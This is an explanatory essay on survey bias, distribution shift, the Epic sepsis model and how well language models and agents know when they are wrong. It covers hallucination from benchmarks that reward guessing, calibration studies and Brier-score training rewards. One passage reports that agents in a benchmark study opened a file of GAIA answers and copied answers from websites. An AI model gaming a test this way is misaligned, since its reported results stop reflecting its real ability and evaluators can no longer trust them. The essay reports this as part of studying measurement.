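*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first vaccine dose. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for India, using the Indian version of the Facebook survey and a telephone survey called CVoter.

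| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in first-dose rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points (May 2021) |
| US, Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 14 points (May 2021) |
| US, Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points (May 2021) |
| India, Facebook | 25,000 a week | 37 points (average) |
| India, CVoter | 2,700 a week | 14 points (average) |

In both countries the smaller survey was more accurate. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the official figure. The US Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10 by April 2021, and the Indian Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 2.

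Small, careful surveys can also be inaccurate. CVoter's 2,700 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of 9, which Yang and colleagues attribute to nonresponse. In *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, von Glasenapp (2025) compared 34 German surveys of adults under 60 with the official rate. Twenty-nine differed from it by more than chance would explain, and most of these were too high. Random samples that combined two ways of reaching people were the most accurate, with a typical error of 4 percentage points. Some self-selected web surveys were also accurate, but accuracy varied more among these surveys than within any other design.

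Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the US Facebook survey, objected to this verdict in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier draft that put the effective sample size at 20. They said they had built the survey to spot local rises in illness, not to estimate national levels. An error that raises every state's figure by the same amount doesn't change the states' order. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, one of the survey's worst moments, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

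They also objected to reading ρ as a measure of data quality. The correlation can rise even when people's habits haven't changed. In the polling example, it rises if ten times as many people answer in the same proportions. It also reflects other kinds of error, such as people misreporting whether they had the vaccine.

Both sides are right about the question they address. Bradley and colleagues also found that the survey's ranking of states agreed much better with the official one by May. But an accurate trend requires a constant error, and the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. The distinction is the same as the one between discrimination and calibration, since data can put cases in roughly the right order and still give the wrong level for all of them.

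### From averages to predictions

A model's accuracy is also an average, so Meng's formula applies to it. Let *Y* be 1 when the model gets a case wrong. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of the ten million cases in a population, and the developer tests it on 100,000 of them. If the model's failures are slightly less likely to get into the test set, with a correlation of −0.005 between *Y* and inclusion, the developer will measure an error rate of about 8.5% and report a standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. Training has the same weakness because it minimizes average loss over whatever cases the data contain.

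But a model predicts from features, so some gaps in the data harm it less than they would harm a plain average. The joint probability of features *x* and outcome *y* is the product of *p(x)*, which describes which cases occur, and *p(y | x)*, which describes how outcomes depend on the features. If only *p(x)* changes between training and use, researchers call it covariate shift; if *p(y | x)* changes, they call it concept shift. Either kind of distribution shift can void the guarantee of conformal prediction, which requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable.

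Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, 900 from older patients, of whom 20% died, and 100 from younger patients, of whom 2% died. A new clinic has equal numbers of older and younger patients. If each group's death rate is the same at the clinic, the change in age mix is called covariate shift, and a model that uses age correctly needs no correction. The overall death rate in the records, 18.2%, is too high for the clinic.

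Reweighting helps when a model is too simple to fit every kind of case and has spent its effort on the common ones. The developer multiplies the loss on each training case by how much more common that kind of case is in use:

$$E_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = E_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)} \times \text{loss}\right]$$

In the example, each older patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each younger patient gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted death rate is 11%, which is correct for the clinic. But weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the few younger patients now carry half the total weight. By the standard formula, the 1,000 weighted records give only as much precision as about 360 unweighted ones. The weighted version of Meng's identity includes the same penalty, so weights increase the error unless they reduce the correlation.

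The equation fails if the clinic also treats children and the hospital never did. The weight for a child would require dividing by zero, and reweighting adult records cannot show how children fare. The result is also unreliable if the hospital has records of only three children, because each record gets a very large weight and the result depends on what happened to those three.

Reweighting also cannot correct for a change in how outcomes depend on features. If the clinic has a new drug that halves the death rate at every age, its true rate is 5.5%, but the reweighted records still give 11% because they have the right mix of ages but outdated death rates. Correcting the estimate requires outcomes from patients who received the drug, or knowledge of the drug's effect from another source.

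The same failure can happen without any change over time, if the people in the data differ from those left out in ways that nobody recorded. After weighting, the Household Pulse survey matched the US population on education, race, age and sex, but it still overstated vaccination by 14 points. Within each of those groups, people who answered must have been more likely to be vaccinated, or to say they were, than people who didn't answer. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points. Even so, von Glasenapp found that weighting generally made the German surveys more accurate.

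Sometimes the data include a person but leave out the outcome. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary counts from insurance claims. Households without insurance make no claims, and they tend to be poor and to have no alarm. A model trained on these counts would learn that poor areas with few alarms have few burglaries, and so would underestimate how well alarms prevent burglary. Giving poor areas more weight would not correct the error, because their counts would still be too low.

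An analyst who can't remove such a bias may still be able to put an upper bound on its effects. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a bound that uses the available variables that affect who gets into the data. In tests on simulated data and on records from All of Us, a US health research program, the bound was less accurate when those variables predicted selection poorly, though the correlations were weak (0.14 to 0.26).

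### Confidence far from the data

A model should become less confident when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network becomes more confident instead. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input.

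If we multiply all of an input's values by an ever larger number, the input eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there, because there are only finitely many regions. Each class's score then changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit, so the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 100%.

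Suppose the score for cat is 2*t* and the score for dog is 1.5*t*, where *t* is how far the input has been stretched. At *t* = 1 the network gives cat a probability of 62%. At *t* = 10 it gives 99.3%, and at *t* = 20 it gives 99.995%, although its training data contained nothing like this input. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence. With a temperature of 2, the network reaches 99.3% at *t* = 20 instead of *t* = 10.

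The fault comes from the shape of the function, and functions with other shapes avoid it. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the input's closeness to each training example. When an input is far from every example, all the scores approach zero, so the probabilities become nearly equal, as they should.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound, but a pixel has a maximum brightness and a language model reads tokens from a fixed list. So it doesn't prove that an image classifier must be overconfident on strange photographs, although Hein and colleagues still found noise images that produced high confidence. Their remedy was to make half of each training batch noise and penalize confidence on it, including on the nearby variation of each noise image that produced the most confidence. This lowered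 confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, with little effect on accuracy in the original task. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network by adding an extra class whose score exceeds those of all the real classes far from the training data.

Milder shifts also damage uncertainty estimates. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods of the time on increasingly distorted images and other shifted data. Every method's calibration got worse as the shift became more severe. Ensembles performed best, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not reliably predict good calibration on shifted data. Newer methods have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. For instance, when Manchingal and colleagues corrupted the supporting text for their language-model system, it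 still gave a single answer to most questions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it plays a part in about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model that uses data already in the hospital's records to score every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

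Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, because it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly.

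Much of the gap came from the outcome the model had learned to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and didn't count alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined and timed sepsis differently.

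This is a change in how outcomes depend on features, even if the patients are identical, because the same patient can count as a case under one definition but not the other. Reweighting the patients would not have fixed it. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that researchers at the university suspected other parts of the record also revealed what clinicians were thinking. A model that relies on such clues can look accurate on old records but be of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis.

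The first model's performance also depended on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that its AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study that looked for reasons for this variation in more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Such models tend to perform worse at hospitals with sicker patients and more sepsis.

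Epic had begun work on a replacement in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version is also a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Retraining on local outcomes addresses both kinds of shift, which reweighting can't do.

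In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. In the table, the threshold is the score at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
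|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon (OHSU) | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version, tested on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and this time the results agreed with the company's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan and not at Emory, so a hospital can't use another's threshold even after local retraining. False alarms also remain common, and staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours.

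These results may somewhat overstate the new model's performance. The test used the definition of sepsis that the new model, but not the old one, had been trained on. Under that definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues consider this a limitation, but they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced. They also followed the developers' recommendations and excluded patients who met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

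A model with a mediocre AUC can still help patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported a trial of the earlier version in its emergency department. When staff could see the warnings, flagged patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than those who received usual care. Emergency patients may be an easier group, since Wong and colleagues think these models do better on sepsis that begins before admission. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the old version. Whether it helps their patients depends on local conditions, which each organization would have to check.

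### When accuracy carries over

In the sepsis studies, the newer model was better than the older one in all four health systems, so a hospital that chose it based on results elsewhere would have chosen correctly. Image models have shown the same pattern. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, following the original method as closely as they could, models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, but those that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. Old test results are therefore a reasonable way to choose between models, but a much less reliable way to predict how often the chosen one will be wrong. For example, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools had lower and more variable AUCs in outside tests than in the company's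 own.

Very broad training data also help, because fewer cases are then unfamiliar. Meng's formula shows that size helps if the data cover most of the population. He compares a random survey of 1% of the population, with a 60% response rate, to an administrative dataset that covers 80% of the population but is not random. The administrative dataset gives the more accurate average unless its correlation between inclusion and outcome is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the limit falls to about 13 times.

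A model trained on much of the public internet has seen examples of most common subjects, so a question about them is unlikely to be far from its data. But coverage should be measured against the cases the model will meet in use. Public text contains few private medical records, so a model can learn from a trillion words and still have seen very few patients' charts. Broad data also do not help when a relationship changes after training. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, every older record describes patients treated under the previous policy.

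## How well do current language models know when they are wrong?

Training data that covers most of the public internet still contains many facts only once and omits others. In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a member of the team, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

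*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these errors to the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to give helpful and truthful answers. The paper argues that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if the text contained none, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing.

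### Facts that appear once

A model can learn to spell a word that is rare in its training text because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday. The removed statement stands in for a new question from the same source, so about 20% of such questions should concern people whose birthday isn't in the training text. This way of estimating what a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing.

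When a base model has no information about a person's birthday, it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. Putting nearly all the probability on one date would risk a very high log loss, because the true date could have a probability near zero. Always declining to answer would also raise the loss if the writers of the training text usually gave the date. So the model produces a random date, which is wrong 364 times in 365, and its overall error rate on birthdays is about 20%.

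The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and *N* is the number of training examples. With *s* at 20%, δ at zero and a hundred million examples, the floor is about 18%. With one million it is only about 8%, because the third term is then almost 12 points.

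The last term, δ, measures a mild form of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often answers that the model gives a probability above 1/*E* occur, in total, in the training text and how often the model produces them. If δ were large, multiplying all those probabilities by one constant would lower the loss, so ordinary pretraining tends to bring δ close to zero.

The theorem rests on a more general result, which compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the base model as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/*E*. Kalai and colleagues prove that

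$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta$$

where *V* is the number of valid answers. For an unknown birthday, each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. The model therefore rejects every statement and is wrong about the half that are true. There are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the formula puts the error rate in writing at 99.5% or more. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

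The general result also covers errors that come from an unsuitable model. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. It struggles partly because it reads tokens, not single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, counts letters reliably because it spells the word first. A better model can remove this kind of error, but no model can work out an arbitrary date that it has never read.

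A finished product can still avoid hallucinating. For example, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program's answers do not follow the training text, which makes δ large. Developers can move a base model in that direction during post-training.

### Tests that reward a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while declining earns none, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests software repair. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a passable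 answer that contains a falsehood.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose the tester wants an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the average gain from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. For 75% the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.)

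Suppose a model is certain of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one in four chance of getting each of the others right. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60 whether or not wrong answers are penalized. If it guesses, it gets on average 10 more right and 30 wrong, so it scores 70 if wrong answers carry no penalty and −20 if each one loses 3 points.

Several school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does could each be better under some unstated penalty, with no way to tell which is better overall. They also want the penalty built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if a dozen better-known tests reward guessing.

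The weakest part of this account is the claim that the tests cause models to guess. The argument shows that guessing raises scores, and the survey shows that this kind of scoring is common, but neither shows how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers' pursuit of these scores. Measuring that would take an experiment in which developers trained the same model under both scoring rules and counted the falsehoods.

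The minimum error rate set by facts that appear only once in the training data also matters less when a model can search the web, because it can look up a birthday instead of remembering it. The reply is that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing. Another complaint is that three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") are too few. "Sometime in autumn" would have been a useful answer about Kalai's birthday, and a long biography can be mostly right. Kalai and colleagues accept this but defend three outcomes as an improvement on two.

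The remedy also requires a model that can estimate *p*. A model that is 90% confident in everything will answer every question when the threshold for answering is 75%, and will score badly. Whether penalties would lead a model to decline to answer when it should depends on how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, which can be measured.

### Hard questions and easy ones

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2025 and earlier to state the probability that each of their answers was right. Five were reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which the study calls chat models, were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The researchers preregistered the study, meaning they filed their plan before seeing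 the results.

The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%, a gap of nine points. Weighting the paper's detailed results by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, also a gap of nine points. Results differed greatly among the six sets of questions. The table averages the results of the eleven models.

| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
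| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from law school admission tests | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging whether a supplied answer is right | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, too confident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect. Confidence that responds too little to difficulty can produce this effect even without a general tendency toward overconfidence. For example, a model that assigned 60% confidence to every answer would be 50 points too confident on questions it gets right 10% of the time and 30 points too cautious on questions it gets right 90% of the time.

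The logic puzzles were easy for some models and hard for others. Four of the eleven models got 95 to 97% of them right, and one of these, o3, was underconfident, with an average confidence of 82%. The other seven were overconfident. They got between 29 and 45% right, but their average confidence was between 64 and 90%. GPT-4o, for example, got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%.

The study excluded 54 replies in which a model answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because its plan had no rule for scoring them. They were a tiny share of the total, but they were the ones where a model expressed doubt as a person would.

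### Guessing a lifespan

Different question sets vary in subject matter as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. In a typical question, the model must guess the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and estimate how likely the guess is to be within five years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

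The right confidence is known exactly, because the US Social Security Administration publishes tables of the chance of dying at each age. If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, the true probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that such a person lives to age *i* and $q_i$ is the chance that somebody who has reached that age dies at it. The researchers had planned to score each guess as a hit or a miss, and reported the change. Scoring by the true probability removes luck from the measurement.

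With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

The reasoning models did far better than the chat models, almost entirely because they judged more accurately how likely their guesses were to be right. Their guesses were only slightly better. On average, they fell within the margin 54.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for the chat models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between stated confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 reported about 80% confidence on average, and its confidence barely changed as the questions got harder.

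Some models had probably memorized the life tables. Another language model, used to check the answers for signs of this, found strong evidence in about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 3. Keeping only the answers with no sign of memorization changes the calibration errors to 0.044 and 0.133. The gap remains, but the evidence for it is weaker because each of the three most affected reasoning models then has 45 answers or fewer. Among the models with hundreds of answers left, Claude Sonnet 4 had an error of 0.071 and GPT-4o had one of 0.084, a small difference.

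### The same task five times

All eleven of those models are old by now. Newer ones appear in Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton University of language models working as agents, which carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser. Its final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

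- from OpenAI, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 at two settings, and GPT-5.5;
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash;
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7.

The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can issue refunds or change bookings. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times and rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100 after each attempt.

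Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, above all in Claude. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which gives the underlying scores, measures it by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Discrimination scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents. The most accurate agent, which completed 80.0% of its tasks, tied for the lowest score, 0.54.

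An agent's calibration can improve simply because it succeeds more often. An agent that reports 90% after every task has a calibration error of 0.60 if it succeeds on 30% of them and 0.10 if it succeeds on 80%, even if it has learned nothing about its own mistakes. The tracker's Brier scores suggest that agents' confidence ratings add little information beyond their success rates. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% gets a Brier score of 0.16, while the most accurate agent's own ratings gave it a worse score of 0.19. Only three of the 15 agents beat a constant report of their own success rate, assuming the table averages success rates and Brier scores over the tasks in the same way. However, an agent doesn't know its success rate in advance on a new kind of task.

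A good discrimination score doesn't prove that a model can recognize its own errors, because the model may only be recognizing hard questions. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a predictor whose confidence depends only on how difficult each question is. It had almost perfect calibration and a discrimination score of 0.83, higher than any of the Princeton agents, but it would assign the same confidence to right and wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues tested ten real methods of estimating confidence on eleven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and most of the methods had this weakness to some degree. Their estimates stayed steady when the wording changed, as they should, but often changed too little when the answer's meaning changed.

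The repeated attempts at each task often ended differently. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero wherever the developer allows it, but small differences in rounding and in how servers group requests remain. They score a task's consistency as

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. The most accurate agent averaged 0.85. Since a split task loses at least 0.64 and at most 0.96, this means that somewhere between 16% and 23% of its tasks had mixed results. For the least consistent agent, at 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%.

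This formula replaces one from an earlier version of the paper. The old formula divided the observed variance by the largest possible variance, but it overestimated the observed variance by a quarter when there were five runs. Every task with any disagreement then got a negative score, which the program rounded up to zero, so a four-to-one split scored as badly as a three-to-two split. Four readers independently spotted the mistake.

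The final version also closed some answer leaks. Agents had been able to open a file containing the GAIA answers, and they often went straight to websites that host copies. An agent that copies the answer has good reason to be confident, so these leaks can distort measures of confidence as well as accuracy. Wrong answer keys can make calibration look worse than it is. On the full τ-bench, an agent that completed a task correctly and reported high confidence could count as overconfident because the key was wrong. Calibration scores rose when the team dropped the faulty tasks.

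Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each with a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. A different scaffold might change the results. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task is worth nearly four percentage points of accuracy, and a strong agent fails few of them, so the discrimination scores there depend on a handful of failures. The researchers measured confidence only by asking the models for it, because users of commercial models can't inspect the internal signals. Those signals might be a better measure.

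### Confidence in this answer, or in the next

If an agent succeeds on a task three times out of five, 60% is the right confidence that its next attempt will succeed. But an attempt that has already finished either worked or didn't, so a perfect judge of that attempt would report 100% or 0%.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, show that the two standards differ by a fixed amount. Let a model solve a problem with probability μ, and let its stated confidence be *c*. Averaged over many attempts, the Brier score against the result of a single attempt is

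$$(c-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

while the score against the model's true ability is only the first term. A model that says 60% about a problem it solves 60% of the time gets 0.24 by the first standard and a perfect zero by the second. A poor score on single answers can therefore reflect variable answers as much as poor self-knowledge.

The difference matters to anyone deciding how many attempts to pay for. The researchers tried to predict the chance that a model would solve each of 500 competition mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts. They tested two predictors on three small open models, Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The first was given whether a single sampled answer was correct. The second was a probe, a simple formula trained to estimate the model's success rate from its internal activity. The probe's mean squared error was 0.015, 0.013 and 0.003 on the three models, compared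 with 0.080, 0.154 and 0.044 for the first predictor.

These models contain usable information about how likely they are to be right, and a trained probe can read it. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, which the big commercial developers don't give their customers. Customers therefore have to rely on the confidence the model reports, which developers can also train.

### Training a model to report its confidence

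Post-training has often made calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that the model was less so after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the model isn't penalized for reporting 100% every time.

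The obvious repair is to make the confidence count. Let *y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be

$$y - (c - y)^2$$

which is the usual reward minus the Brier score for that answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is *p*, and the expected reward is then $p^2$. This grows with *p*, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.20.

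Mehul Damani and colleagues trained models with a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The models became much better calibrated than ones trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and were about as accurate. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, by Hu and colleagues, reviews similar attempts for longer texts, where a model has to mark which of many claims are doubtful. Rewarding models for this reduced unmarked falsehoods but did not eliminate them.

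This training requires an answer key to calculate the reward, so it suits mathematics and trivia better than legal advice. The model also learns how accurate it is on the training questions, which may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Even so, the training is a more direct remedy than changing how public benchmarks are graded, because a developer can adopt it alone. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that some kind of deliberate training produced the recent gains in calibration, but the companies don't publish enough about their methods to confirm it.

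### One failure or several?

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues argued that overconfidence is part of a much broader problem, miscalibration, which they divide into four types. In each type, something a model produces fails to match what it should.

| Type | What should match | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Samples, and odds given in the prompt | Asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may say 7 over 60% of the time |
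| Semantic | Confidence, and correctness | A model confidently states that "strawberry" has two Rs |
| Distributional | The variety of outputs, and the variety of good answers | Stories repeat the same few plots |
| Metacognitive | A model's estimate of its ability, and its success | A model spends nearly 1,000 tokens on 2 + 3 |

One argument is that separate remedies for language models' errors leave a common fault in place, which is that the models are poor at judging what they know. A search tool, for example, supplies missing facts but doesn't make the model better at telling which facts it lacks. More random sampling makes all outputs more varied, including answers to questions with only one right answer. Sending each question to a specialist model still requires something to judge which specialist is competent.

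This framework is useful for sorting failures, but it's less clear that it explains them. The paper calls it "diagnostic rather than causal", but later says that lasting progress requires "targeting this root". If the framework is only diagnostic, it can hardly be wrong, because one can describe almost any systematic error as a mismatch between what a model does and what it should do. If it is causal, training a model to report accurate confidence about facts should also make its random numbers more even and its stories more varied. A reward based on the Brier score would be a good test of this, since it directly changes only the second type.

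The birthday example counts against the causal version. A base model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, and that is why it hallucinates. A finished model that guesses because the test doesn't penalize guessing may also have perfectly calibrated probabilities. In both cases, the problem is that the model states a date without its probability, or that a scoring rule rewards this, and better calibration of the underlying probabilities would not fix either.

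Hu and colleagues also deny that calibration will improve by itself as models become more capable, citing a study in which models with 70 billion weights were no better calibrated than models with half a billion. That study measured the probabilities of generated text, whereas the Princeton study, which found newer models better calibrated, measured stated confidence in finished tasks. Both findings can be true, but together they make it harder to treat miscalibration as a single quantity.

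The paper mainly recommends that developers report calibration alongside accuracy. Reporting only the expected calibration error would not be enough, because it ignores discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. The paper also recommends the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The third type is also difficult because nobody can look up the correct distribution of plots for a children's story, as they could a coin's stated odds or the answer to a trivia question. Somebody has to choose the collection of stories that the model's output should resemble, and two reasonable people could choose differently and so disagree about whether the model is miscalibrated.

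## What happens when someone else chooses the cases?

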